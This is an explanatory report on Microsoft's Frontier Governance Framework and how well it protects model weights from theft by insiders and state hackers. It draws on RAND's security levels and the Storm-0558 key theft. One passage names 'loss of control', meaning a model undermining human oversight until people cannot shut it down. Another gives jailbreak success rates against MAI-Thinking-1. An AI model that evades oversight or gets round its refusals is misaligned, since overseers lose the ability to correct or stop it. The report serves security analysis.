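# Microsoft's Claims About Access to Its AI Models, Judged by Its Security Record

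## Model weights, insider access and Microsoft's part in frontier AI

Microsoft trains its own large AI models and runs data centres where other companies train and serve theirs. In February 2025 it published a document on how it handles the dangers of its most capable models. The current version is the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), or "the Framework". A few of its sentences describe which employees may access a model's weights and how Microsoft protects the weights from everyone else. Outsiders cannot inspect those arrangements. To judge these claims, readers need to know something about what weights are, how companies usually guard them, and who tries to obtain them.

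### What weights are, and why a theft is permanent

A large AI model is stored mostly as a very long list of numbers, called the model weights. Training adjusts these numbers step by step until the model predicts text, images or sound well. The rest of the model is its architecture, a much shorter description of how to combine the weights.

Microsoft finished the first stage of building MAI-Base-2, called pre-training, in October 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *微软AI负责人* (2026). At one or two bytes each, the weights take up roughly 3 to 6 terabytes, so they fit on a single large hard drive and cost almost nothing to copy. Le Monde Informatique reported in *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2* that producing them took 38 days on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. That is about 1,700 years of work for one chip.

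*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the US non-profit research organisation RAND, starts from the imbalance between what it takes to train a model and what it takes to use a stolen one. The field takes most of its vocabulary from this study. A thief who has the weights avoids gathering the data, doing the research and paying for the training. The thief still needs the model's architecture, which they may be able to infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND put the cost of that computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

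A company can cancel a stolen password or replace a stolen key, but it cannot disable a stolen copy of a model's weights. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its day leaked irreversibly, and cites press reports on a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Microsoft (2024) made much the same point in comments to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, writing that once others hold the weights, the developer can no longer monitor or prevent misuse and cannot "take back" what it has released. Those comments dealt with deliberate publication, but a developer has no more control over a stolen copy.

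Most customers never have access to a model's weights. They send requests over the internet to an interface (an API), and the provider runs the model on its machines and returns the answers. The provider can refuse a request, watch for abuse, close an account or withdraw the model. Someone who holds the weights is not subject to these controls and can retrain the model to drop its safeguards. An API does not fully protect a model, though. RAND lists attacks in which an outsider queries a model often enough to reconstruct or imitate it, and the experts it consulted mainly agreed that they were uncertain how feasible such attacks are.

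The size of model weights gives defenders one advantage, since terabytes are hard to move unnoticed. Know-how is much harder to protect. RAND's follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), points out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to give away a training technique.

### The ordinary controls

An access control list records which accounts may read, change or run a file or system. When people change teams or projects end, their permissions stay on the list until somebody removes them. Security staff call this upkeep access control list "hygiene", a term Microsoft uses in the Framework. Under the rule of least privilege, each account gets only the permissions its work requires, preferably for a limited time. Microsoft (2023), in a statement of its AI safety policies for that year's UK AI Safety Summit, described this practice at its data centres, where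 staff with an approved business need get time-limited entry and the company logs the requests. That passage covers physical entry to the data centres, not who can open a file of model weights from a computer.

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. Encryption at rest protects a stored file if, for instance, someone steals the disk, and encryption in transit protects it on the network. Neither protects the weights while the model is running, because the processor needs them unencrypted to calculate. Encryption in use requires confidential computing, in which special hardware keeps the data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a sealed part of the chip that even the machine's administrators can't access. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that this was the right next step, though in mid-2024 RAND considered it not yet ready for production. In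 its 2023 statement, Microsoft claimed to encrypt weights at rest and in transit "where applicable" and mentioned no other kind of encryption. Encryption also does little to stop an employee whose everyday tools decrypt the weights.

An access log records who opened what and when, but it does not stop anyone by itself. A person or program has to read it, and an intruder must not be able to edit it.

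Multiparty authorisation works more directly. It requires a second employee to approve a sensitive action, such as exporting a file of weights, so bribing or impersonating one employee is not enough.

Isolated environments keep the weights on machines with few or no connections to anything else. A less strict version lets researchers run experiments through a narrow interface that has no command for copying the weights. Another measure caps the rate at which data can leave. At one megabyte per second, the 2.8 terabytes of a model the size of MAI-Base-2 would take about a month to copy out. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought a rate cap would be extremely useful and nearly free, while others expected it to fail and to severely hinder legitimate work.

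### Outsiders, impostors and insiders

An outsider with no account has to break in through a weak point, such as an outdated program, a badly configured server or a supplier's software. Prompt updates and well-kept access lists provide much of the protection against such attacks.

An outsider can get past the access list by taking over the account of an employee who is on it, either by tricking the employee out of a password or by infecting a laptop. Hardware security keys make this harder. Once an account is taken over, the company depends on limits to what the account can reach, on somebody noticing odd behaviour, and on second approvals. Some attackers forge the login itself. In the Storm-0558 intrusion of 2023, a China-linked group did this with a stolen Microsoft signing key, a secret that a service uses to sign the tokens showing that a user has logged in.

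A malicious insider is an employee or contractor who misuses access that the company granted. There is no stolen password to detect, and the insider may know which actions trigger alerts. RAND describes how a foreign intelligence service can recruit such people without revealing itself. Its recruiter can pose as anyone and tailor the story to the target, so that an employee who thinks AI is moving too fast hears about a plan to slow it down. Recruiters also use bribes and threats against relatives, and intelligence services place trained candidates in jobs.

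RAND observes that work against insider threats also reduces the risk from attackers who masquerade as insiders. But defences against impostors often do not protect against real insiders. A hardware key that keeps an impostor out does not stop the person who owns it from misusing their access. Tighter logins are therefore weak evidence that a company is protected against its own staff.

### The RAND security levels

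To compare defences, RAND graded attackers into five classes by resources and skill and defined a security level for each, SL1 to SL5. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, catalogued 38 ways of stealing weights, and scored how feasible each would be for each class of attacker. They generally assigned a control to the level of the weakest attacker who could plausibly carry out the attack it counters. The levels are cumulative, so SL3 includes everything in SL1 and SL2.

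| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some of the controls added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | Access control and an access log; least privilege; multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Weights only on servers; logging of all sensitive interactions; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and malicious insiders | Approval by a second person; narrow interfaces to the weights; an insider threat programme |
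| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage; confidential computing; hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely disconnected network for stored weights; supervised access for everyone |

Two features of the table are directly relevant to Microsoft. Access lists, least privilege and logs, the controls that companies mention most readily, belong to the lowest level. Insiders first appear at SL3, and RAND describes them as one of the biggest risks for a system that has reached only SL2.

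The scale is a structured summary of expert opinion, and nobody has tested it against real thefts. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed fundamentally about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 controls would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, and others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND considered SL5 out of reach in 2024. Work on it has since begun, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn the level into requirements for data centres.

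Strong protection for one copy of the weights doesn't help if an attacker can steal a second, poorly guarded copy. In the talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart said that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, which would fail RAND's SL2 requirements.

### Microsoft as developer and as host

Microsoft came late to building frontier models because its contract with OpenAI barred it from pursuing them independently until the two companies renegotiated in 2025 (The Next Web, *Microsoft just shipped the clearest signal yet*). In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, formed a "superintelligence" team. *Building a hill-climbing machine* (Suleyman, 2026) announced seven in-house models in June, including MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model trained from scratch. By July, Microsoft was moving some app features from OpenAI and Anthropic models to its own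 (Stan, 2026, *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps*). It released MAI-Base-2 in October and another seven models in November (Microsoft AI, 2026, *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance*). The Framework's promises about the weights of Microsoft's own frontier models had little to apply to when it first appeared, but they now cover models that a competitor or a foreign state might well want.

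Microsoft's other, older role is hosting OpenAI's models. In its 2023 statement, the company said OpenAI was developing new frontier models on supercomputers in Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing business. Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models and builds them into its Copilot products. A host must have a model's weights on its machines to serve the model. Microsoft's administrators, login system and physical security therefore help protect OpenAI's weights as well as Microsoft's own, even though the Framework mainly covers models that Microsoft develops.

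Microsoft's role as OpenAI's partner conflicts with its role as a competitor, because the partnership gives it privileged knowledge of OpenAI's models. According to 凤凰网, which was relaying a Business Insider story, Suleyman told staff in October that MAI-Base-2 outperformed the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 with a quarter of the training compute. He said the comparison drew on technical information Microsoft holds about OpenAI's models. The report gives no indication that anyone opened OpenAI's weights to make the comparison.

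In the Framework, Microsoft bases its security approach on the fact that it "operates the infrastructure" on which its own models run. But the June models are also available through outside providers, including Fireworks and Baseten, and Suleyman promised that developers would be able to tune the weights themselves. If such a provider runs a model on its own machines, the model's security also depends on the provider's staff and passwords. These may not be the models whose theft would matter most, but the arrangement limits how well Microsoft can protect them by controlling its own cloud.

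### Controls that nobody outside can see

Companies have good reason to say little about their defences, since a full description would also help attackers. RAND accepts that companies cannot responsibly share much of this information. As a result, even specialists have to guess. In the talk, Thiergart could give only a personal estimate of current practice in the field, because the facts were "not publicly stated anywhere".

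The lack of any reported theft of Microsoft's weights is mildly reassuring at best. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced groups go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the most serious state operations they knew of had never become public.

When outsiders cannot see the controls a company describes, they have to judge the description by other evidence. In probability theory, an observation supports a claim to the extent that it is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. A company's own assurance that it restricts access is therefore weak evidence, because a company with loose controls would probably publish the same assurance. An investigation by outsiders who can read internal records is much stronger evidence, because it could have either confirmed or contradicted the claim. Breaches, slow repairs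 and inaccurate statements in other parts of the business are harder to weigh, because they count against the claims about model weights only to the extent that the same people, login systems and habits protect both those parts and the weights.

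## What the Frontier Governance Framework promises, and when the promises apply

The security promises fill less than one page of the fifteen-page Framework. They come in three tiers, based on how dangerous Microsoft judges a model to be. The specific promises about employees' access to weights apply only once a model scores high. Anyone who wants to rely on them has to know what the wording commits Microsoft to and whether the model has ever received such a score.

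### The security text

The lowest tier covers every model that triggers the leading indicator assessment, a first screening by general capability benchmarks. Microsoft promises these models "robust baseline security protection" but does not describe it. On the same page it lists standards and guides that it will apply "as relevant and appropriate", among them a US government catalogue of security controls (NIST SP 800-53), the SOC 2 auditing standard and RAND's 2024 study of weight theft. That qualifier gives Microsoft wide discretion. RAND's study, for example, sets out five levels of security, and a company can follow its advice at any of them.

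The Framework also lets Microsoft tailor security to each model, based partly on how customers access it. This flexibility makes sense because an openly published model needs no protection against copying, but it means outsiders cannot tell from the Framework which measures a particular model has.

For a model that scores high on at least one dangerous capability, Microsoft promises "security measures protective against most cybercrime groups and insider threats". "Most" may apply only to cybercrime groups, which would make this a promise to protect against insiders in general, or it may apply to insiders too. The second reading is more plausible, because no company can stop every employee who turns against it. This is the only sentence in the security text that names insiders as attackers.

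Microsoft then gives examples of what it requires at this tier. The one about employees combines access control list hygiene with a limit on access to the weights of its most capable models "other than for core research and for safety and security teams". Microsoft promises only to limit access for people outside those teams, which leaves room for exceptions, and it sets no limit on the size of the teams.

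It also does not define "core research". *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft AI's technical report on its in-house reasoning model, gives an idea of how many kinds of work involve the weights. Microsoft AI trained the model on 8,192 chips at one site, with software that saves complete copies of it during training. It trained three specialist versions, merged them into one, and adapted the result to run on a second type of chip. Engineers who maintain the cluster or run the model for customers probably need access to machines that hold the weights, and Microsoft decides whether their work counts as core research.

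Microsoft's full promise about encryption is "Model weights are encrypted." A company could truthfully say this if it encrypted the weights only on disk. Microsoft does not mention confidential computing, which would also protect the weights while the model is running.

The remaining example is red teaming, in which testers try to steal the weights as a thief would. This is potentially the tier's most valuable promise, because it would produce evidence about whether the other controls work. Microsoft commits to using outside testers "where appropriate" and to simulating "relevant threat actors", but it does not commit to a testing frequency or to publishing any results.

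For a model with a critical score, Microsoft promises "the highest level of security safeguards" but concedes that the necessary practices still need work. It says requirements "will likely include" hardened workstations with enhanced logging, and physical limits on how fast data can leave the machines or networks that hold the weights. The caution is fair, since RAND also considered its top security level out of reach in 2024, but the wording doesn't commit Microsoft to any of these measures.

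On RAND's scale, the attackers in the high tier best match SL3, the first level that covers malicious insiders. But Microsoft mentions none of the main controls that SL3 adds, such as approval by a second person, and the access lists it does mention belong to SL1.

Microsoft does not name states as attackers in any tier. It may have been thinking of them when it wrote the critical tier's limits on outgoing data, which resemble a control that RAND adds at SL4, the first level designed with leading state-sponsored groups in mind. But the protection promised for a high-scoring model, as written, does not cover a state-linked espionage group such as Storm-0558.

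### What the text leaves out

Several facts that would decide how well the weights are protected from Microsoft's own staff are missing from the Framework:

- The number of people with access. Microsoft gives no figure and no target.
- Second-person approval. Nothing in the text requires another employee to agree before someone copies or exports the weights.
- Logs, and how long Microsoft keeps them. The high tier contains no promise of logging at all. "Enhanced logging" appears only in the forecast for critical models, where it describes workstations.
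- Review of what permitted employees do. Cleaning up an access list removes people who have moved on. It does not catch a researcher who has every right to be on the list and copies the weights one night.
- Cloud administrators, contractors and outside hosts. Microsoft does not place any of them inside or outside the permitted groups.
- Independent verification of the security measures.

Microsoft relies mostly on its own people for verification. The Framework is subject to internal audit and board oversight, and executive officers or their delegates approve each release. Outside experts can help test a model's capabilities, but internal staff who are independent of the development team decide whether to involve them. The security text mentions "third parties" only as possible red teamers. Microsoft does separate some testing from product development, which is useful, but these testers still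 work for Microsoft. According to its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a filing with the OECD, a central red team that is independent of the product teams manually tests models designated high risk, while the teams that build the other models generally test those themselves.

Employees can also report concerns, anonymously or not, about how Microsoft carries out the Framework. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes changes to the company's whistleblower process to cover concerns about AI. Employee reporting is the only listed check that does not depend on managers choosing to look for problems.

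Microsoft presents its requirements as examples, so it may well have more, and the gaps do not prove that the controls are missing. The need for secrecy explains some of the gaps better than others. A thief would gain from knowing which alerts fire and when. It is harder to see what a thief would gain from learning, for example, that two people must approve every export or that the company keeps its logs for two years.

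### From a benchmark to a score

Microsoft's stronger promises depend on a series of decisions that it makes itself, starting with which models to screen. Under the 2026 text, it screens models covered by the frontier rules of laws such as the EU AI Act and two US state statutes. It also screens models that it has fine-tuned using more than a third of the computing that went into the base model, even if another company, such as OpenAI, built the base model.

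The screening uses benchmarks for six general abilities: general reasoning, scientific and mathematical reasoning, reasoning over long texts, spatial understanding, autonomous planning with tools, and advanced software engineering. Microsoft accepts only benchmarks that the best models have not yet mastered, with top scores typically below 70%. It runs the screening during and after pre-training, after the later stages of training, before release, and then at least every six months.

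None of the six directly tests a dangerous skill. Microsoft treats general ability as an early sign of such skills and plans to move towards testing them directly. Until it does, the method suits large general models better than small specialised ones. A small model that is good mainly at breaking into computers might do poorly on spatial understanding and long texts and still be very dangerous.

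A screened model gets a deeper assessment if it shows "frontier capabilities", a phrase Microsoft no longer defines. The 2025 version defined it as a significant jump past the existing frontier on one general ability, or better-than-frontier results on most of them. A model that only equalled the best competitors would not have qualified, so it could have been as dangerous as any model on the market and never received a score. Without the definition, Microsoft can apply a lower threshold, but outsiders can't tell whether it does.

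In the deeper assessment, testers try to bring out the most a model can do. They may fine-tune it, write better prompts, connect it to tools or have several copies work together. They then rate it against Microsoft's written thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyberoperations and advanced autonomy. The thresholds for the last two are as follows.

| Score | Offensive cyberoperations | Advanced autonomy |
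|---|---|---|
| Low | Helps people find public information about threats, but is no real use for planning or carrying out an attack | Handles a few basic tasks, such as software work that takes a person less than an hour |
| Medium | Helps low-skilled people with simple phishing or spoofing by automating parts of the preparation | Handles software work worth a few hours, but needs a person when something complex goes wrong |
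| High | Gives people with low to medium skill meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks, for instance by finding chains of unknown flaws | Does several days' worth of general work and recovers from complex errors, or does nearly all coding as well as an expert |
| Critical | Gives low-skilled people meaningful help in finding and exploiting major flaws, or gives a well-funded expert group new ways into hardened targets | Takes over the whole of AI research and development at a fraction of the cost of human labour |

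A single high score triggers the high security tier, but the thresholds are loose. The framework doesn't say how to measure "meaningful" help, and its autonomy scale leaves a gap between a few hours and several days, so a model that reliably does one full day's work fits neither medium nor high. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds because the science of testing is young and the thresholds have to work for very different models. That is reasonable, but it also lets a developer interpret a threshold so that its model stays below it.

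Two further rules could lower a score. One is that testers may consider how much a model adds to existing tools, including models with openly published weights. Comparing a model with open-weight ones makes some sense for security, since a thief gains little by stealing a model no better than one anyone can download. But Microsoft's comparison also covers other available tools, which would include paid services. A thief with stolen weights can avoid the controls on those services, so comparing the model with them would understate what the thief gains.

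The other rule is harder to defend when the risk is theft. It lets testers consider "potential system-level mitigations", such as filters around the model, when they assign what Microsoft calls a pre-mitigation score. Those filters run on the provider's servers, so they would not restrict a thief who ran the stolen weights elsewhere. If testers lowered a model's rating from high to medium because they expected good filters, the weights would lose the stronger protection. The Framework does not show how much this factor counts in practice.

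The Framework currently provides no way to score a model for loss of control or harmful manipulation, both of which Microsoft added to its list of tracked capabilities in 2026. By loss of control, Microsoft means a model's ability to undermine human oversight until people can no longer reliably direct it or shut it down. The Framework states that scores rest on the thresholds in its appendix, but for these two capabilities Microsoft says there only that it is still researching how to evaluate them and what level of risk to accept. A model could therefore show alarming signs of either and remain in the baseline tier, unless it also crossed a threshold for weapons, cyber or autonomy.

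The framework also leaves a gap in timing, because Microsoft commits to putting the extra measures in place "prior to deployment", while someone can steal the weights from the first days of training. The early screenings help because they can bring baseline protection forward, but the framework does not require the high-tier controls before the deeper assessment is complete.

### A model that moves from medium to high

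Suppose Microsoft trains a large general model and plans to sell it in Europe, where the law treats it as a frontier model. The first screening happens during pre-training, and the undefined baseline protection applies from then on. After training, the model does well enough on the benchmarks to go to the deeper assessment. The testers find that it can do a few hours of programming but gets stuck on complicated errors, and that it can help a novice prepare phishing messages, so it scores medium on both autonomy and cyber.

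Microsoft can now release the model under its ordinary rules for responsible AI, and only the baseline requirements apply to its weights. Microsoft lists the limit on access outside core research, the encryption and the practice thefts as requirements for high-scoring models, so it could skip all three for this model without breaking the Framework. It might apply them anyway, since it already claimed in 2023 to use some encryption for weights.

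Seven months after the release, Microsoft connects the model to new tools and trains it further. The regular screening shows a jump in the model's capabilities. Microsoft has to repeat the deeper assessment because the model's risk profile has changed materially. This time the model finishes three-day assignments and recovers from its own mistakes, so it is rated high on autonomy.

The protection against most cybercrime groups and insiders, the access limits, encryption and red teaming now apply. Microsoft must also add safety measures until the rating with those measures falls to medium or low, and if Microsoft cannot achieve that, it must pause development and deployment. The stronger security should stay in place after the rating falls, because it depends on the pre-mitigation score. This is sensible, because training a model to refuse dangerous requests lowers its final rating but does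 not make the theft of its weights less dangerous.

However, the model is already in use, so the "prior to deployment" deadline has passed. Microsoft sets no other deadline for shortening the access list, and does not explain what happens to copies that people made while the score was medium. If the new score comes from the tools rather than the further training, those older copies are just as capable once someone connects them to similar tools. An employee who took the weights in month three would then have a high-risk model in month eight, even if Microsoft later restricted access.

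### What changed between 2025 and 2026

Microsoft barely changed the security text when it revised the Framework. It removed a duplicate paragraph, apparently left in the February 2025 version by mistake, and corrected a few words. The promises about access, encryption and red teaming are the same. Most of the changes concern which models go through the process and how often Microsoft reassesses them.

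| Subject | February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models that get the first screening | Those that Microsoft optimises for frontier capabilities or expects to have them, and any pre-trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations | Those under frontier rules in applicable laws, and those fine-tuned with more than a third of the base model's computing |
| Definition of "frontier capabilities" | In a footnote | None |
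| Repeat of the deeper assessment | At least every six months | After material changes to a deployed model's risk profile |
| Discussion of how to improve the Framework | Every six months | At least every twelve months |
| Publication of revisions | On adoption, "where appropriate" | Within 30 days for material revisions |
| Tracked capabilities | Three | Five |

The new scope covers more models on training compute alone, because the EU AI Act presumes that extra duties apply once a model's training exceeds 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Microsoft's old trigger. The scope may be narrower in another respect, because Microsoft has dropped its rule of screening any model it expected to be exceptionally capable, whatever its size. A small but unusually capable model now falls within scope only if a law covers it or heavy fine-tuning produced it.

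The revised framework replaces the six-month cycle of deeper assessments with a test of material change. This can bring an assessment forward when a model changes quickly, but someone at Microsoft has to decide that the change is material, whereas the fixed schedule required no such decision. The six-monthly benchmark screening remains as a partial safeguard. The 30-day deadline for publishing revisions is a clear improvement, since the old wording let Microsoft choose whether to publish them on adoption.

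In its 2026 transparency report, Microsoft wrote that the changes "do not reflect shifts in operational policy". This is hard to reconcile with the move away from deeper assessments every six months. The statement would be true if Microsoft still does these assessments every six months but no longer promises to, if it never did them that often, or if no model had yet reached the deeper assessment, so there was no practice to change. These explanations have very different implications for how closely Microsoft follows its own framework.

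In 2025 Microsoft listed RAND's study among its sources of best practice, and in 2026 it added that it uses RAND's security levels as a benchmark for protecting "unreleased model weights" and critical infrastructure. It does not name a level, so the statement is compatible with SL2 as well as SL4. "Unreleased" is also unclear. It may mean weights that Microsoft has not published for download, which would cover nearly all of its valuable models, or only the weights of models it has not yet launched.

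The February text appears to be the latest version of the Framework. The transparency report, which Lagonsin covered on 7 September in *Microsoft tightens AI governance as agentic risks rise* (2026), still links to it. Under its own schedule, Microsoft has until February 2027 to discuss the next revision.

### Microsoft's own models and their assessments

MAI-Thinking-1 is the best documented of Microsoft's in-house models, and its size shows how much the choice of trigger matters. Microsoft AI trained the base model on 33.55 trillion tokens and reports that about 34.7 billion of its weights are active for each token. A common rule of thumb puts training at six arithmetic operations per active weight per token:

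6 × (34.7 × 10⁹) × (33.55 × 10¹²) ≈ 7 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about a fourteenth of Microsoft's old trigger. It is also below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, but the estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Another 3 × 10²⁴ operations in that stage would put the model over the EU threshold. The published figures are not enough to determine whether MAI-Thinking-1 had to go through the Framework.

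Its successor, MAI-Base-2, almost certainly exceeds the EU figure. Microsoft AI reports that the main training run for the older base model lost 51 hours, or 10% of the total, to overhead. The run therefore took about 21 days, and each of its 8,192 chips did roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. At the same rate, the 38 days on 16,000 chips reported for MAI-Base-2 amount to about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. This estimate is rough because the newer run may have been more efficient, but each chip would have had to be nearly five times faster for the total to reach 10²⁶. MAI-Base-2 would probably have fallen below the old compute trigger, but the new legal one should apply if Microsoft offers the model in Europe.

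The safety testing of MAI-Thinking-1 was extensive, but it did not show how much harm the model could help with if its refusals were removed, which is what decides the security tier. Red teamers tried to get the model to break its rules in more than 2,170 conversations. In a separate automated test, tricks to get past its refusals worked 4.4% of the time in their simplest form and 26.8% of the time when the attack adapted to the model's answers. These results show how reliably the model refuses, but a thief can train the refusals away. Microsoft AI put structured tests of dangerous capabilities "out of scope for this release".

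Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* contains no Framework score and refers readers to the technical report for safety evaluations. Several of its fields, including the acceptable use policy, are marked as not supplied by the provider. Under the Framework, Microsoft promises to publish a model's risk classification, with care over sensitive details. A missing classification does not by itself show a breach. The law may not have covered the model, the first screening may have found nothing that called for a deeper assessment, or Microsoft may have assigned a score and left it off the card. Neither document provides evidence that the high tier's access limits have ever applied to these weights.

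Microsoft's marketing is in slight tension with the first two explanations. Microsoft AI's product page, *MAI-Thinking-1*, advertises the model as "frontier-class" and as competitive with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on a software engineering test. "Frontier" need not mean the same thing in marketing as in a formal definition, and being competitive with a rival would not have met the 2025 definition. But customers who read the page might assume that Microsoft protects the model as one of its most capable.

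Microsoft built MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, a model for finding software flaws, on MAI-Thinking-1, according to CBINEWS's *微软AI安全新方案* (2026). A Microsoft tool that sends up to 90% of queries to this model and the rest to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 95.95% of the tasks in CyberGym, a benchmark of software vulnerabilities, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. If Microsoft made the model by fine-tuning, the Framework would require a screening only if that took more than a third of the computing used to train the base model, or about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Specialising a model usually takes far less. So a model could become much better at finding flaws without triggering the rule, though one of the laws might still bring it under the Framework.

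The benchmark result is a strong reason to run the deeper assessment, whether or not the model meets the numerical trigger, because discovering unknown flaws is close to Microsoft's own example of what earns a high cyber score. The result does not establish that the model deserves that score. The threshold is whether a model meaningfully helps attackers of modest skill cause serious disruption, and a defender's tool that finds flaws may fall well short of that. A partner model also contributed to the result.

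The case has since grown stronger. In November, Microsoft AI announced that its next-generation model, MAI Cyber 2 Flash, beats the quality of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark of this kind at less than 2% of the cost per task. TrustList's *MAI Cyber 2 Flash* (2026), citing Microsoft's figures, reports that the model solved 92.3% of the tasks after Microsoft excluded 92 of the 905 for overlapping with the training data. In the same announcement, Microsoft AI said its programming model, MAI Code 2, reaches 98% of the coding quality of GPT-6.1 Sol, which is relevant to the autonomy threshold for expert-level coding. It is unclear whether either model has a Framework score.

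Microsoft also plans a model that fits the Framework's access promise badly. In his June announcement, Suleyman described a frontier model for medicine that the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, will own and first use in its own environment. If this means the weights will be stored on systems the hospital controls, limiting which Microsoft teams can open them would address only part of the risk.

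At the other extreme, TrustList reports that Microsoft will offer MAI Cyber 2 Flash only inside its own security products, starting in mid-December. This makes the model harder for customers to misuse but doesn't change how many Microsoft employees can copy its weights. The Framework's promised limits on employee access apply only after a model receives a high score.

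## The Storm-0558 intrusion and the Cyber Safety Review Board's findings

In 2023 the China-linked group Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior US officials. The US Cyber Safety Review Board ("the Board"), a panel of officials and private-sector experts that investigated major cyber incidents for the Department of Homeland Security, spent seven months on the case. The Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is a rare outside account of how Microsoft guarded a key that almost nobody should have been able to access.

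### How a consumer key opened government mailboxes

A Microsoft mail server opens a mailbox for anyone who presents a correctly signed token, so someone who steals the signing key can get in without a password.

Microsoft ran one identity system for consumer accounts, such as Hotmail, and a newer one for companies and governments. Each had its own keys, and a consumer key was not supposed to open a work mailbox.

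Replacing keys regularly, known as rotation, limits how long a thief can use a stolen one. Microsoft had automated rotation in its enterprise system and meant to do the same in its consumer system, whose design was more than 20 years old, but had not done so by 2023. Employees replaced the consumer keys by hand, infrequently, and stopped altogether in 2021 after a major cloud outage linked to the manual process. Microsoft had no automatic system to alert the responsible teams to old keys. One key, issued in 2016, was due to be retired in March 2021, but Microsoft delayed this because of unexpected difficulties in strengthening the consumer key systems. The key still worked two years later.

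The separation between consumer and enterprise accounts had also broken down. According to Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), the company began in September 2018 to publish in one place the data for checking both consumer and enterprise signatures, because customers wanted applications that worked with both kinds of account. A service that used this common source had to check that a signature was genuine and that the key was allowed to sign for that type of account. Microsoft described the second check in its documentation but did not build it into the software library it gave developers. The developers of its mail systems switched to the common source in 2022 and did not add the second check because they assumed the library did both, so a token signed with a consumer key could then open a work mailbox.

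The old key and the missing check together gave Storm-0558 access to essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. The key could also have given the group access to other applications that accepted its signature. After extensive log analysis, Microsoft told the Board it was confident that the group had used the key only for email.

### Detection by a customer

The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. On 15 June 2023 its security staff saw odd activity in its mail system, and the next day they received several alerts from a rule they had written and nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi". The rule flagged programs that opened mailboxes in unusual ways, using a log called MailItemsAccessed, which Microsoft then supplied only with a premium licence. State had paid for that licence, but few if any of the other victims had. The rule had produced false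 alarms before, but State investigated anyway and contacted Microsoft on 16 June.

Microsoft first suspected stolen passwords or a compromised device. Around 26 June, its investigators realised that the tokens were signed with the 2016 key and that Microsoft's identity system had never issued them. In the Board's chronology, Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June, before this discovery, and the Board does not explain this order. The invalidation seems to have worked, since Storm-0558 tried and failed to make new tokens with the key and almost immediately began sending phishing messages to get back into the same mailboxes.

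By then the group had broken into accounts at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns, and Congressman Don Bacon. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone and had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. It could have taken far more with this key. Microsoft believes the group held back partly to avoid detection, which would mean that the intruders' caution, rather than Microsoft's controls, limited the number of victims.

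Missing logs made the damage hard to reconstruct. Microsoft first told the Commerce Department that the group had taken the department's data on 21 June, but logs it supplied later showed access from 6 June. Microsoft switched on the premium log for victims who had not paid for it, but could not give them earlier records. The published starting date of 15 May is also uncertain. Standard practice was to keep logs for only 30 days, so evidence that the group had used the key months earlier might no longer have existed.

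### The unexplained theft of the key

Microsoft does not know how or when Storm-0558 obtained the key. It drew up 46 hypotheses, including a quantum computer that could break the encryption and an insider who copied the key when Microsoft created it. Nine months after the intrusion was discovered, Microsoft was still investigating them. In September 2023 it had said publicly that the key had probably come from a crash dump, a snapshot of a failed program's memory. It corrected that statement six months later.

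The theft still has no confirmed explanation. In the latest update to its page about the investigation, from March 2024, Microsoft gives a "leading hypothesis" that operational errors let key material leave the secure signing environment, and the group then accessed it through an engineer's compromised account. Microsoft has found no crash dump containing the key, and it did not keep logs that could show the theft.

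Storm-0558 compromised the engineer's account in an earlier intrusion. The engineer worked for Affirmed Networks, a 5G mobile technology company that Microsoft finished buying in April 2020. Microsoft believes the group had already compromised the engineer's device by then. After the purchase, Microsoft gave the engineer a corporate login that worked from the compromised device. The group captured an authentication token and replayed it to pose as the engineer on Microsoft's network. Between April and August 2021, it looked through internal documents, especially those about how Microsoft manages Azure and user identities. Microsoft links this intrusion to the stolen key mainly because it knows of no other intrusion by the group, and it gave the Board no direct evidence of a connection.

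The engineer was a legitimate employee, so even a perfectly maintained access list would have let the intruders in. Inspecting the device before it connected might have stopped them.

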